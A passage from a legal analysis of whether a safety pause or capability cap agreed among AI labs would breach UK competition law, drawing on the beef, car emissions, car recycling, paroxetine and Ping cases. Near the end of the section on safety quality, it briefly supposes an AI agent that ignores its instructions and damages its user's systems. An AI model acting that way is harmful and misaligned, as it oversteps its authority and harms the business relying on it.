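The Irish courts still had to decide whether the scheme qualified for exemption. In 2006 the High Court judge had accepted that it would save costs but, according to The Irish Times' *Competition Authority loses beef processors' challenge*, found too little evidence that consumers would receive a fair share of the savings. In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another* (2009), the Supreme Court of Ireland sent the question back to the High Court for a fuller analysis. Mr Justice Kearns described the processors' initiative as far removed from more objectionable cartels and noted how open they had been with the Authority. The processors would not have to put an exact value on the benefit to consumers.

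No court made a final ruling on whether the scheme qualified for exemption. The European Commission submitted written observations in 2010, only the fourth time it had intervened in a national court in this way. In January 2011 BIDS withdrew its claim for exemption before the High Court ruled and agreed to pay a substantial part of the Authority's costs, according to the Irish competition regulator's account, *Beef Industry Development Society Investigation* (CCPC, 2011), and the scheme remained prohibited. The Authority published guidance that June. *The Legacy of BIDS*, by the law firm William Fry, describes it as a warning that agreements to reduce capacity are likely to be restrictions by object and that firms seeking an exemption face a high burden of proof.

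The case therefore leaves open whether an agreement to hold back can be exempted if its benefits are large enough. More than seven years also passed between the Authority's application and the settlement. A six-month pause would end long before a case of that length did, and the labs would have to decide for themselves at the outset whether their agreement qualified.

### Where a pause resembles the beef scheme

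In the six-month pause, three labs give up their separate decisions about how much to invest in larger models and when to train them. That fits the Court's description of cooperation replacing the risks of competition. The labs' stated reason for needing an agreement strengthens the fit. Anthropic said that one lab pausing alone would only change which lab was in front, and losing the lead to a rival that keeps going is one of the risks of competition.

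The labs might answer that the market has failed, since each of them would prefer a slower race but none can slow down alone. The beef processors made a similar argument. The Irish courts accepted that normal market forces were unlikely to remove the surplus soon and that it would eventually cause heavy losses. The European Court knew this and still found a restriction by object. So a lab that proves it faced a real collective problem would probably still have most of its case for an exemption to make.

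BIDS also argued that its scheme was milder than others the Commission had dealt with, because the processors were not freezing capacity or leaving it unused, exchanging information, or setting quotas. The Court did not say how it would have treated an agreement with those features, but it counted the levy's tendency to freeze production against the scheme. Labs that agreed to a pause or cap would be doing much of what BIDS said the processors were not doing. A training pause is a freeze on larger models, and a compute cap sets something like a quota for each training run. The labs would also need to exchange information, at least through an auditor, to check compliance.

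### Differences that would not help the labs much

The labs would point out that a pause leaves all their current models on sale. BIDS had a similar argument: the remaining processors could meet all the demand for beef, and the High Court did not expect overall production to fall. Trstenjak answered with an example of a market with two suppliers and a large surplus. If one closes by agreement and the other serves everyone, customers can buy as much as before, but competition has largely gone. The remaining processors had also stayed free to set prices and increase capacity, just as the labs would remain free to compete over today's models.

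The pause being temporary would not help much either. The labs could argue for a narrow reading of what the Court said about time limits, because the two-year and five-year restrictions supported plant closures that BIDS meant to be lasting, whereas everything in a pause ends. This is a fair distinction, but the Court did not suggest that short restrictions are inherently harmless. Six months is also a long time in an industry where one lab, Anthropic, released new models twice within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. The length of the pause would matter more under section 9, in showing that the restriction went no further than necessary.

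Openness and political support would matter little at this stage. BIDS had a study partly funded by the government, encouragement from a ministerial task force and a long correspondence with the regulator. Trstenjak observed that none of this amounted to compulsion by the state.

### Differences a UK court could treat as relevant

The beef scheme was designed to make competitors leave the market. The European Court of Justice began its explanation of the scheme's object with the change in market structure, and it limited its formal answer to agreements "with features such as those" in the processors' standard contract. A training pause would leave as many labs as before, all with their staff, data centres and customers. This is the labs' best ground for distinguishing Irish Beef, and the Court itself relied on it in Cartes Bancaires.

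A pause would also do nothing to keep newcomers out. The beef processors prevented new competitors from using their old plants, while a lab outside the pause could go on training and might catch up. Among the participating labs, though, the pause would tend to preserve the existing order, because a lab in third place could not overtake the leader by training a larger model. The levy protected the processors' market shares in much the same way.

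The absence of payment in a pause seems less important. Trstenjak called the beef scheme the "buying off" of competition, and money persuaded firms to leave the industry, but the Court's objection to replacing competition with cooperation did not depend on anyone being paid. Each lab in a pause also gets something valuable from the others, their promise to stop as well. If the labs agreed on a cap that any of them could exceed by paying into a common fund, the payment would work much like the €11 levy. The labs could cite the French card charges in reply, but those charges served a payment system that the banks shared.

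The two agreements also differ in purpose. The processors cut capacity to raise their profits, and Trstenjak thought this aim inevitably restricted competition. A safety pause has an aim outside the market and may cost the labs revenue. An authority would reply that a pause also spares each lab the expense of the next training run. The Wouters principle, which BIDS did not benefit from, determines whether public aims such as safety get special treatment.

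Finally, Irish Beef was about how much meat the industry could process, and nobody suggested that the meat would be worse. A pause limits how good the next product can be. Trstenjak wrote that competition gives consumers innovative products as well as low prices, and that agreements to restrict investment can damage this function, but the Court did not take up the point. Its judgment is therefore stronger authority against limits on quantity than against limits on technical development. The European Commission later addressed limits on technical development in two cases about cars.

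## The car emissions and car recycling cases on agreeing not to do better

The Irish beef processors agreed to limit how much they could produce. In the two car cases, manufacturers could still sell as many cars as they liked, but they agreed not to compete over how far those cars went beyond the legal minimum. The car cases are closer to a capability cap, under which labs would keep selling models and limit only how good the models could be.

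### How the size of a tank limited the cleaning of exhaust

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, gases that are harmful to breathe. Many diesel cars remove them by selective catalytic reduction (SCR). The car injects AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water, into the hot exhaust, where it forms ammonia. In a catalyst, the ammonia turns the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Injecting more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, up to a point, but the separate AdBlue tank then needs refilling sooner.

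The size of the tank and the distance between refills therefore limit how much AdBlue a car can use. If a 16-litre tank has to last 10,000 km, the car can use an average of 1.6 litres per 1,000 km. A manufacturer that wanted to use 2.4 litres would have to fit a 24-litre tank or ask drivers to refill after about 6,700 km. Bigger tanks take up space and frequent refills annoy drivers, but a manufacturer might accept either drawback if it hoped to sell a cleaner car or feared that a rival would.

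Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche) removed that fear. On 25 June 2009 they agreed on small tanks with a range of 10,000 km, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish text of its official summary. The Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department to the companies, adds that they also exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption, and that the conduct lasted until 1 October 2014. A company that knew its rivals' tank sizes, ranges and expected consumption could work out roughly how thoroughly their cars would clean exhaust gas, so it had little reason to pay for cleaning beyond what the law required. In a passage quoted by the emissions website DieselNet, the Commission said the companies had removed uncertainty about such "over-fulfilment".

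On 8 July 2021 the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875,189,000. Daimler had revealed the cartel and paid nothing. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) reprints the press release, in which Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of EU competition policy, described the case as technical cooperation that had gone wrong.

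### A restriction by object without price-fixing

DieselNet reports that this was the first EU cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development. The companies had not fixed prices or divided up markets or customers. The Commission still found a restriction by object, so it did not have to prove that any car would have been cleaner without the agreement.

The Commission had to explain why this agreement was harmful by its nature, because matching the treaty's example of a limit on technical development was not enough. It reasoned that carmakers can compete on tank size, refill range and the effectiveness of exhaust cleaning. By coordinating tank sizes and ranges, the three groups had reduced their uncertainty about what the others would offer. That was liable to weaken competition over these features and so limit technical development and customers' choice. The Commission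 added that the rules protect competition as such, as well as the immediate interests of consumers.

Much of this follows from T-Mobile, where the Dutch operators had removed uncertainty about what they would pay dealers. The carmakers did the same for an engineering decision. It is harder to say whether the harm was obvious enough to skip proof of effects. Under Cartes Bancaires, experience justifies skipping that proof for price-fixing, and nobody had much experience of cartels that limited only technology. The Commission treated the novelty of the case as a reason to lower the fines, but not as a reason to examine effects. All the carmakers received a further 20% reduction, according to Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case*.

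No court tested this reasoning, because the companies settled. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* describes the Commission's wider provisional case of April 2019, which alleged that the companies had used regular technical meetings, the "circles of five", to hold back SCR systems from 2006 to 2014 and particle filters for petrol cars from 2009 to 2014. The case moved to a settlement procedure in February 2021, and the final decision covered a shorter period and left out the petrol filters. The Commission may have dropped those allegations because they were hard to prove, or to reach a settlement.

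The decision has only persuasive value in the UK, and the older EU judgments that carry more weight offer limited help. The CMA has cited a 2014 General Court judgment about the French professional body for pharmacists to show that an agreement to limit technical development can be a restriction by object. But that body had also tried to impose minimum prices for laboratory tests, so the judgment is weak support for condemning a limit on technology alone.

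### The technical cooperation that officials accepted

The carmakers had worked together on SCR in many other ways. In its letter, the European Commission's competition department listed eight that it saw no reason to investigate further, and explained why.

| What the carmakers did together | Why officials did not object |
|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company supplied its own settings for each car model |
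| Focused their joint development on liquid SCR systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies |
| Standardised the neck of the AdBlue tank | Any bottle or pump would fit, which saved money |
| Wrote specifications for SCR parts | The specifications set minimum quality, and each company could demand more |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could sell one fluid for all cars with liquid SCR systems |
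| Discussed how cars should warn drivers to refill | Customers did not appear to choose cars by their warnings, and common ones could help people who changed cars |
| Discussed a supply network for AdBlue | Cars with SCR needed one, provided that companies shared demand data only in anonymous and combined form |
| Prepared a common position on future emissions laws | They could try to influence legislation, but not use the talks to coordinate their conduct |

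In several of these cases the companies remained free to do better than the others. They could agree on a minimum performance for a part, but not on a limit to how well a car would perform. They could share a tool as long as each company decided for itself how to use it. For AI labs, this would favour shared testing software and minimum security requirements that any lab may exceed.

The last row is directly relevant to the events of 2026. Labs that jointly ask a legislature to impose a capability cap are trying to influence legislation. If they also agree to observe the cap while they wait for the law, they are coordinating their conduct, and the officials' reasoning no longer applies. The letter states the department's views and is not a Commission decision, so even in the EU it offers guidance but not immunity.

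### The pact on advertising recyclability

The CMA's decision of 1 April 2025, *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features*, dealt with a milder agreement. It involved most of the large carmakers selling in the UK: BMW, Ford, Jaguar Land Rover, Mercedes-Benz, Mitsubishi, Nissan, Peugeot Citroën, Renault, Toyota, Vauxhall and its sister company Opel, and Volkswagen. Two trade associations also took part, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) and the UK's Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders.

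European law required manufacturers to design cars so that at least 85% of each could be recycled and 95% recovered, a wider measure that includes burning waste for energy. Manufacturers were free to do better and to advertise it. From 29 May 2002, they agreed not to advertise figures above the legal minimum. In 2007 they wrote this down in the ELV (end-of-life vehicle) Charta, which committed them to "avoid competitive race" in publishing such data. They also extended the agreement to the share of recycled material in new cars, although Renault refused that part.

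The agreement had no formal means of enforcement, but the companies watched one another. In October 2012, a Jaguar Land Rover employee noticed that a competitor's brochure described a new model as about 95% recyclable, and wrote to the competitor and ACEA. The competitor promised to change the brochure. Two weeks later, the same employee heard of a proposal to let companies declare higher rates and told colleagues that it could create a "competitive battle zone", which was "just what we have spent years avoiding". The CMA found that the agreement lasted until September 2017.

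The carmakers had a partly unselfish reason. An Opel employee told the CMA that if companies competed on these figures, they would end up exaggerating them, until someone claimed to recycle more than 100% of a car. She said the public would then accuse the industry of not taking its responsibilities seriously. She also thought customers did not care much about recyclability.

The CMA found a separate infringement in the carmakers' agreement not to pay the businesses that recycled old cars for them, but that was a conventional buyers' cartel and matters less here. Fines for the two infringements totalled £77,688,917, according to the CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case*. Its figures for each company add up to about £62 million for the advertising agreement, or four fifths of the total. One likely reason is that the CMA starts its calculation from a company's turnover in the affected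 market, which for advertising was the sale of all new cars and vans in the UK. Mercedes-Benz had reported the conduct and paid nothing. On the same day, the European Commission fined carmakers and ACEA about €458 million over parallel conduct in the EU, as Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* reports.

### How little harm the CMA had to show

The CMA classified the advertising agreement as a restriction by object and made no finding about its effects. It applied the Cartes Bancaires test but set a low threshold for how important the feature had to be. The CMA accepted that recyclability may not have been a key consideration for many buyers, but held that being a "potential" parameter of competition was enough. Silence in advertising might even have delayed buyers' interest in recyclability.

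The CMA also thought that the agreement could have reduced the incentive to invest in more recyclable cars. Some manufacturers gave evidence that they had still invested and innovated, and several had exceeded the legal minimum. The CMA declined to assess this evidence because it did not need to consider the agreement's effects. If the CMA treated an AI capability cap as a restriction by object, a lab could expect it to decline to assess evidence that the lab had kept improving its models in other ways.

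The CMA relied mainly on advertising cases for legal support. In 2001 the General Court considered a ban on comparative advertising by European patent attorneys and described advertising as important to competition. It did not expressly call the ban a restriction by object. The CMA inferred that the court had treated it as one because the court had not asked for an analysis of effects. This inference is reasonable but open to argument.

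The CMA also cited two of its own guidance documents. Its guidance on environmental agreements treats an agreement that limits competitors' ability or incentive to innovate beyond a sustainability goal as a likely restriction by object. Its 2023 guidance on agreements between competitors similarly analyses a common understanding not to sell products that exceed regulatory requirements. The CMA had therefore accepted the reasoning in Car Emissions before it decided the recycling case.

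The CMA did not go as far as the Commission. It cited Car Emissions in support but said it was not finding that the carmakers had restricted the characteristics of the cars themselves. All the companies that paid fines had admitted the infringement and given up their right to appeal to the CAT. The decision is therefore good evidence of what the CMA would argue against a group of labs, but much weaker evidence of what the CAT would accept.

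### Whether the reasoning extends to a capability cap

A capability cap is an agreed ceiling on technical performance, which is how the Commission saw the carmakers' agreement on AdBlue tanks. The comparison is especially close for a cap on training compute. The carmakers agreed on tank size and refill range, which together restricted the supply of AdBlue for cleaning the exhaust, but they did not agree on how clean the exhaust should be. Labs with a compute cap would likewise restrict an input without fixing the result. They could still improve their models with better data and methods, just as a carmaker could have looked for ways to get more cleaning out of each litre of AdBlue.

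The labs would also find it hard to deny that they compete on capability. They publish test scores with each new model, and customers choose between models partly on what they can do. If recyclability was important enough for the CMA, capability certainly is. The CMA treated the words "avoid a competitive race" as evidence that the carmakers saw recyclability as something they might compete on. Labs that justify a cap as a way to end a race would supply the same kind of evidence about capability.

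A less ambitious pact could conflict more directly with the recycling decision. Suppose the labs set no cap but agree not to publish scores above a certain level on tests of hacking ability, hoping to reduce the pressure to race. They would be hiding from customers one way in which some models are better than others. They could say that the scores also attract criminals, which is a better reason than the carmakers had, but the CMA would have a recent decision on a very similar agreement to start from.

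The main argument against extending the cases to a cap is that the carmakers held back a feature that protected people, while a cap holds back a feature that its supporters believe would endanger them. The agreement in Car Emissions was against the interests of both customers, who lost a choice, and the public, who stood to breathe dirtier air. A cap would make customers wait for a better model, but the public might be safer in the meantime.

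At the object stage, the Commission's reasoning in Car Emissions does not depend on whether the suppressed feature is good for the public. Suppose the same companies had agreed that none of their cars would exceed 200 km/h, because faster cars kill more people. Some customers choose a car for its speed. Each company would then know how fast its rivals' next cars could go, and would have less reason to develop faster ones. Each step of the Commission's reasoning would apply just as it did to the tanks. The CMA remarked that investment in recyclability may have been in the wider public interest, but its finding did not rest on that.

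So whether an innovation is good or bad does not affect whether it counts as a feature on which companies compete. The other parts of the test leave more room to distinguish a cap from the car cases, because a court must also look at an agreement's objectives and legal context, and both differ. In the car cases, legislation set minimum standards, and the recycling rules were also meant to inform consumers so that they could change their behaviour. The carmakers' pact worked against that purpose. A cap would not undermine legislation in this way, because no UK law sets a minimum capability for AI models or encourages labs to exceed one. The CMA might reply that Parliament, by setting no limit, has left the matter to competition.

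The environmental guidance warns against holding back innovation that would serve a public goal, and the labs could argue that a cap holds back innovation that would threaten one. This argument distinguishes the guidance but gives the labs no authority that supports their cap. Under Irish Beef, the cap could still have a restrictive object even if it also pursued a legitimate aim.

The CMA would probably treat a broad cap on general capability as a restriction by object, and it could give a coherent explanation for doing so. It is much less certain that the CAT would agree, because it would have to extend two settlement decisions, neither of which binds it, to an agreement whose public purpose is the opposite of that in those cases.

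A narrow cap would be easier to defend. If labs agreed not to release models that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, they could argue that no lawful customer wants that ability and that they do not compete on it. The Commission's officials reasoned similarly about the AdBlue warnings. But the knowledge behind such an ability may also be useful to a drug company, and the recycling decision suggests that even modest customer interest could be enough to defeat that argument. The labs would need to define the cap so that it blocked help with making weapons without blocking help with drug research.

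### Agreeing on how little safety to provide

Roger Alford, an American antitrust scholar and former Justice Department official, has pointed to a related danger. If labs agree on how little safety to provide, they are fixing quality. Buyers pay for a model's reliability, resistance to misuse and data privacy as well as its capability. Rivals that agree to offer less safety at the same price harm buyers much as they would by raising the price.

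Suppose three labs agree that each will test a new model for four weeks before release and no longer. One lab might otherwise have tested for eight weeks to win over cautious customers such as banks. Under the agreement, it can save the cost of the extra testing, knowing that no rival will test for longer. This is almost exactly what the carmakers did, and here the labs could not say that they were suppressing something dangerous. An agreement to test for at least four weeks would be different, because each lab could still do more, as the carmakers could with their specifications for parts.

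Even a standard worded as a minimum can become a limit on what companies advertise. The recycling law set only a minimum, but the carmakers agreed not to advertise that they exceeded it. Labs could do the same with a safety standard by assuring one another that none of them would claim to be safer than it required. An industry body that wants its standard to remain a minimum should keep such assurances out of its meetings and let members advertise any extra testing they do.

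Alford's point can also help the labs. If safety is part of a model's quality, a cap that makes models safer improves quality in one respect while reducing it in another. The labs could argue that the overall harm to customers is then too uncertain to find that the cap restricts competition by object, and that an authority should have to examine its effects.

One weakness of this argument is that the gravest dangers of frontier AI would fall largely on people who are not the lab's customers, or who would suffer whether or not they were. A bank does not get a better product because its model is less likely to help someone else start an epidemic. The labs would also be choosing the balance between capability and safety for every customer, whereas without the cap customers could choose between more and less cautious labs. The argument is therefore strongest for a cap on models whose faults would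 harm the customers themselves, such as an agent that ignores its instructions and damages the systems of the company using it.

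## The paroxetine case on delaying a product, and how an agreement escapes the object category

The carmakers settled, but the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) spent five years fighting a finding that it had restricted competition by object. It had paid makers of cheaper copies of its medicine paroxetine to stay off the UK market. The copies were not yet on sale there, just as the models that a training pause would delay do not yet exist.

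### How GSK paid its challengers to wait

GSK sold the antidepressant paroxetine under the brand name Seroxat. Its patent on the active ingredient expired in January 1999, but it held later patents, mainly on particular forms of the ingredient and how to make them. By mid-2000 GSK knew that several makers of generic medicines (copies of branded ones) were preparing to enter the UK market. It made agreements with three of them: IVAX, Alpharma and Generics (UK), known as GUK.

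GSK had sued GUK over one of the later patents and obtained an injunction that kept GUK off the market until the trial. The two companies settled on 13 March 2002, the day before the trial was due. GSK agreed to buy GUK's stock of paroxetine for $12.5 million, pay up to £0.5 million of GUK's legal costs and give it a "marketing allowance" of £1.65 million a year. GUK could also resell 750,000 packs of paroxetine made by GSK. In return, GUK promised not to supply any other paroxetine in the UK while the arrangement lasted. Alpharma accepted a similar settlement that November.

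The market opened in December 2003, after GSK lost a case against another generic company. Within three months the price of the 20 mg tablets had fallen by 34%, and within a year by 69%.

In February 2016 the CMA fined the companies a total of £44.99 million. It valued everything GSK had given the generic suppliers at more than £50 million. It found that the GUK and Alpharma agreements broke the Chapter I prohibition by both object and effect. The IVAX agreement fell outside Chapter I because the law at the time excluded agreements between a supplier and its distributor.

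The companies appealed to the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT), which in 2018 referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU answered them in *Generics v Competition and Markets Authority* (2020), one day before the UK left the EU. The CAT then applied those answers in *Generics (UK) Limited v Competition and Markets Authority* (2021) and upheld the CMA's findings.

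### When a company with nothing on sale is a competitor

GUK and Alpharma argued that they had not been GSK's competitors, because they were not selling paroxetine in the UK and a patent stood in their way. The CJEU asked whether they would have had "real and concrete possibilities" of entering the market without the agreements. Wanting to enter is not enough, but an authority does not have to show that entry was certain.

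A generic company is a potential competitor if it meets two conditions:

- It has a firm intention and an inherent ability to enter. The evidence is what it has done to prepare, such as seeking a licence for the medicine, building up stock, challenging the patents or starting to market the product. These steps must enable it to enter soon enough to put pressure on the existing supplier.
- It faces no insurmountable barrier. A patent whose validity is in dispute does not count as one, and neither does a temporary injunction, because neither settles who would win at trial.

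The CJEU went further and treated a genuine dispute with an uncertain outcome as evidence that the companies were potential competitors. The existing supplier's behaviour can also confirm that they were. If it pays a challenger to delay, it evidently sees the challenger as a threat, and a larger payment is stronger evidence.

Alpharma was the harder case because it was more cautious than GUK and had promised the patent court not to launch before judgment. But the CAT noted that Alpharma had its UK licences, a supplier for the ingredient and contracts for making the tablets. A month after giving its promise, Alpharma told the manufacturer to go ahead with packing. The CAT found that without the promise Alpharma would probably have launched despite the risk of losing the patent case, and that this intention was firm enough.

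The three labs in the six-month pause already sell competing models, so an authority would not need this test to show that they are competitors. It would need the test if the pause included a new lab that had not released anything. Such a lab would resemble Alpharma if it had booked its chips, gathered its data and set a date for its first large training run, but not if it had only announced that it aims to reach the frontier.

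The test also helps to answer a possible argument from established labs that a model nobody has trained yet is too speculative to count as competition. A training run can disappoint, and a finished model can fail its safety tests. But the patent cases were just as uncertain, and the CJEU held that this uncertainty was part of the competition between the companies. On that reasoning, three labs each preparing a larger model are competing to produce the next one, even though any of them might fail.

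The labs would have a stronger argument if one of them had already decided, for its own reasons, not to release a particular model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. A later agreement not to release that model in its existing form would remove little competition, because OpenAI no longer had a firm intention to sell it.

### Payments with no other explanation

The CJEU accepted that companies may settle genuine patent disputes. A generic company might give up because it expects to lose, and the patent holder might have good reasons to pay it, such as covering the generic company's legal costs or buying goods from it. But a settlement is a restriction by object if the payments "cannot have any explanation other than" the companies' shared commercial interest in not competing on the merits.

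To decide this, a court adds up everything of value the generic company receives, including indirect benefits such as the profit on reselling the patent holder's own product. It then asks whether anything legitimate the company gave in return explains the net gain. If nothing does, the court asks whether the gain was large enough to encourage the company to stay out of the market.

Suppose a generic company thinks it has a 50% chance of winning its patent case and would earn £10 million if it won. It accepts £7 million to settle, of which £1 million covers its legal costs. The other £6 million is more than the £5 million it could expect on average from fighting on, so the payment can be a reason to stay out of the market even though winning would earn the company more. The CJEU does not require an authority to work out such figures, since nobody can know how the trial would have ended.

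The CAT found that GSK's "marketing allowances" were unrelated to any marketing the companies expected to do. GSK had also paid well over the cost of production for GUK's stock. Both generic companies settled because the terms were better than continuing to litigate, not because they thought they would probably lose.

The CAT compared GSK's agreements with a deal that simply lets a generic company enter before the patent expires. Such a deal would also be a compromise over an uncertain patent, but customers would benefit from earlier price competition. Under GSK's agreements, customers kept paying almost the same price and the companies shared the profit.

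### What claimed benefits have to show

GSK and some of the other companies argued that the agreements had helped consumers. Average paroxetine prices had fallen by up to 4%, and some packs had better labels. The CJEU agreed that a court should consider pro-competitive effects even when deciding whether an agreement is a restriction by object. But the parties must prove these effects, which must be relevant, specifically related to the agreement, and significant enough to raise a reasonable doubt about whether the agreement was sufficiently harmful to competition.

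A court considers an agreement's benefits to competition to judge how serious the agreement is, and so whether the authority must prove its effects. The CJEU stressed that this is not a general weighing of good effects against bad. The benefits of GSK's agreements were too small to take them out of the object category, and slight compared with those of independent generic entry. GSK limited how many packs the generic companies received, so they had no interest in competing on price.

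Relevance would be the greatest difficulty for a safety pause. The CJEU was discussing effects that increase competition, and a lower risk of catastrophe is a different kind of benefit. The labs would need to connect safety to the market, for example by showing that they used the six months to develop a common reliability test, and that banks previously unable to compare models could then choose between them. That would strengthen competition over reliability.

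The labs would still have to show that the benefit came from the pause. If they could have developed the test while continuing to train larger models, the benefit would come from their joint testing work instead. They might plausibly reply that their safety staff could not finish the test while also checking new models every few weeks, but they would need evidence such as staffing records and testing backlogs. A court could take account of safety as a public good only by another route, such as the Wouters principle or an exemption.

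### A pause in which nobody is paid

The labs would argue that their pause differs from GSK's agreements in both ways that mattered, because no money changes hands and safety explains the delay. Chillin'Competition's *Case C-228/18, Budapest Bank* (2020) gives this argument some support. It reads the CJEU's paroxetine ruling as requiring an authority to show that an agreement has no plausible purpose except to restrict competition. If that is right, a pause with a credible safety purpose is not a restriction by object.

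That reading is broader than what the CJEU decided. The court devised its test for settlements of genuine patent disputes, where a company may have a good legal reason to stay out of the market. It said that an agreement to share or close off a market restricts competition by object even when disguised as a settlement. It also repeated from Irish Beef that competitors may restrict competition by object when they replace the risks of competing with cooperation. A lab that joins a pause gives up a training run that it has every right to start. The CMA would argue that this makes the pause more like a plain agreement not to compete than like a settlement.

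The absence of money would not settle the matter either, because the CJEU counts anything of value, and each lab receives its rivals' promise to stop. An authority could argue that this promise persuades each lab to hold back, as GSK's payments persuaded GUK. It would say that a lab could stop by itself if danger were its only reason.

The labs have a good reply in Anthropic's point that a lone pause only changes which lab is in front. A lab that cares only about safety would therefore want its rivals to promise to stop too, but so would a lab that wants to avoid an expensive race. Since either motive could explain why each lab pauses only if the others do, a court would have to look at the detailed terms.

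The CJEU said that payments in a settlement can be justified if they are appropriate and strictly necessary for the parties' legitimate objectives. If a court took a similar approach to a pause, it would ask whether safety explains each term. Safety could explain a halt, until the models pass agreed tests, to training runs above a stated size, but not a promise to keep the prices of existing models unchanged or a minimum period that continues after the models have passed.

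Side deals would be especially damaging. The leading lab might persuade a smaller rival to join by giving it free computing power, or a licence to resell the leader's current model up to a fixed volume. The licence would be very close to GSK's supply of a limited number of packs, and a court would want to know what the leading lab got in return. The exchange could be legitimate if the smaller lab used the computing power to run safety tests for the whole group, but if it did nothing except pause, the deal would be much like those in the paroxetine case.

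The CMA could also cite the CJEU's remark about patents that public authorities, not private companies, should ensure compliance with legal requirements. The labs could fairly reply that no public authority had set a limit for them to enforce, but this might not help them much, because it would confirm that they had chosen the limit themselves.

### Whether a pause is too new to condemn without studying its effects

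The labs' best support for a full study of effects is Budapest Bank (C-228/18). The CJEU decided it in April 2020, early enough that UK bodies must generally stay consistent with it. Banks in Hungary had agreed a uniform interchange fee, which a shop's bank pays to the customer's bank when the customer pays by card. The Hungarian competition authority treated the agreement as a restriction by object.

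The CJEU held that an authority can find a restriction by object only if there is enough reliable experience to show that agreements of that kind harm competition by their nature. Without such experience, the authority must assess the agreement's effects, according to Bristows' *More objects and effects under Article 101*. De Bandt's *Stricter conditions for finding a restriction of competition "by object"* adds that the authority must also assess effects if the uniform fee may have increased competition or kept fees from becoming excessive.

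Lawyers for the labs would argue that nobody has reliable experience of AI pauses, or of what customers lose when a lab trains a model six months late. They would add that the two car cases ended in settlements and concerned features that protected the public.

The reply draws on the Lundbeck litigation, which concerned deals that delayed generic versions of another antidepressant, citalopram. HSF Kramer's *CJEU confirms pay for delay approach and upholds decision in Lundbeck cases* (2021) explains that the European Commission's 2013 decision against Lundbeck was its first against a pay-for-delay agreement. The CJEU still upheld the finding that the agreements restricted competition by object. An agreement can therefore fall into the object category even if no authority has condemned one of its type before.

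In a 2016 passage on the Lundbeck agreements, which the CAT quoted, the General Court said that competitors could see from the treaty itself that agreements to exclude some of them from a market were illegal. It added that presenting such an agreement as a patent settlement did not make its illegality completely new. The court was considering whether the companies could have foreseen a fine, but the same reasoning helps an authority that needs to show relevant experience. The authority can rely on experience of agreements that keep competitors out of markets, even if it has none of the particular legal form.

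The outcome therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the pause. A court could describe it as an agreement between leading rivals to hold back a better product. Authorities have long experience of agreements to limit output and some experience of agreements to limit technical development. They have almost no experience of temporary safety measures that end when models pass agreed tests, which is how a court could describe the pause more narrowly.

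The medicines cases do not fully support the broader description. The CJEU could rely on the well-known fact that medicine prices fall sharply when generics arrive. Courts have no similar record of what happens when a frontier model arrives late. The argument from novelty is therefore serious for a short pause tied closely to tests. It is much weaker for an open-ended freeze by all the leading labs, because a court would need little specialist knowledge of AI to recognise such a freeze as a limit on production and investment.

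Even if the argument succeeded, the dispute would only move to the agreement's effects, where GSK and the others also lost. The CAT thought GUK was as likely to win its patent case as to lose it, and that if it had won, generic competition would probably have started about a year earlier. The CJEU had ruled that an authority need not show that the generic company would probably have won, so long as it considers what could realistically have happened without the agreement.

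The CMA had reduced the fines by 10% for novelty and the long delay before its investigation, and the CAT raised this reduction to 40%. This and other changes cut the total to about £27.1 million. But the CAT refused to cancel the Chapter I fines altogether, because the test was whether the companies could have been unaware that their agreements were anti-competitive, not whether they knew the agreements were illegal. The misleading "marketing allowances" counted against them.

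Labs that paused openly would have no such labels to explain away. They could still find it hard to claim ignorance, because Amodei has publicly described some coordination as "legally challenging". If any lab refused to join on competition grounds, ignorance would be harder to claim, since the CAT noted that some generic companies had turned down similar deals with Lundbeck because they realised the deals were anti-competitive. The first labs fined for a pause might receive a reduction like GSK's, but the CAT pointed out that companies in later cases would have a precedent to warn them.

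## Ping and the Wouters principle on what a legitimate aim can change

GSK could explain its payments only by the delay they bought, but Ping, a golf club maker, had a reason for its restriction that the CMA accepted as genuine. The CMA still fined Ping in 2017, and Ping lost its appeals in two courts. Its case shows that a good motive might do little to help labs that pause because they are worried about safety.

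### A ban that was meant to help golfers

Ping sells its clubs in the UK through about 1,200 authorised dealers and thinks customers should buy a club only after a fitting. A fitting takes 30 to 90 minutes. The dealer measures the customer, watches test swings, records the ball's flight on a monitor, and recommends a club of the right length, angle and grip. Dealers can't do this through an online checkout, so in the mid-2000s Ping banned them from selling its clubs on their websites, though they could still display the clubs and prices there.

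The CMA treated the ban as a restriction by object and fined Ping £1.45 million. It recognised that the ban's genuine aim was to promote fitting, as the Competition Appeal Tribunal (2018) noted when Ping appealed. In the Court of Appeal's *Ping Europe Ltd v Competition and Markets Authority* (2020), Lady Justice Rose recorded that this aim did not change the CMA's view of the ban because, as in the beef processors' case, good intentions do not stop an agreement from having a restrictive object. The CMA then considered separately whether the aim justified the ban and decided it did not.

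The CAT criticised the CMA's method but reached the same result. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the CAT accepted that Ping was pursuing a legitimate commercial aim, but agreed with the CMA that Ping could have promoted fitting in less restrictive ways. The ban also served that aim imperfectly. Dealers could take orders by telephone, and Ping accepted that it could not require them to turn away a customer who came into the shop and declined a fitting.

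A court could examine a pause in the same way. Suppose labs say they fear models that can carry out cyberattacks, but their agreement stops only larger training runs and lets them release smaller models with the same ability. The court would doubt that this fear was the reason for the agreement.

The CAT cut Ping's fine by £200,000, to £1.25 million. Ping asked the Court of Appeal to overturn the infringement finding or else reduce the fine significantly, but the court dismissed the appeal in January 2020 (Brick Court Chambers, *Court of Appeal delivers significant judgment on restriction of competition by object*, 2020).

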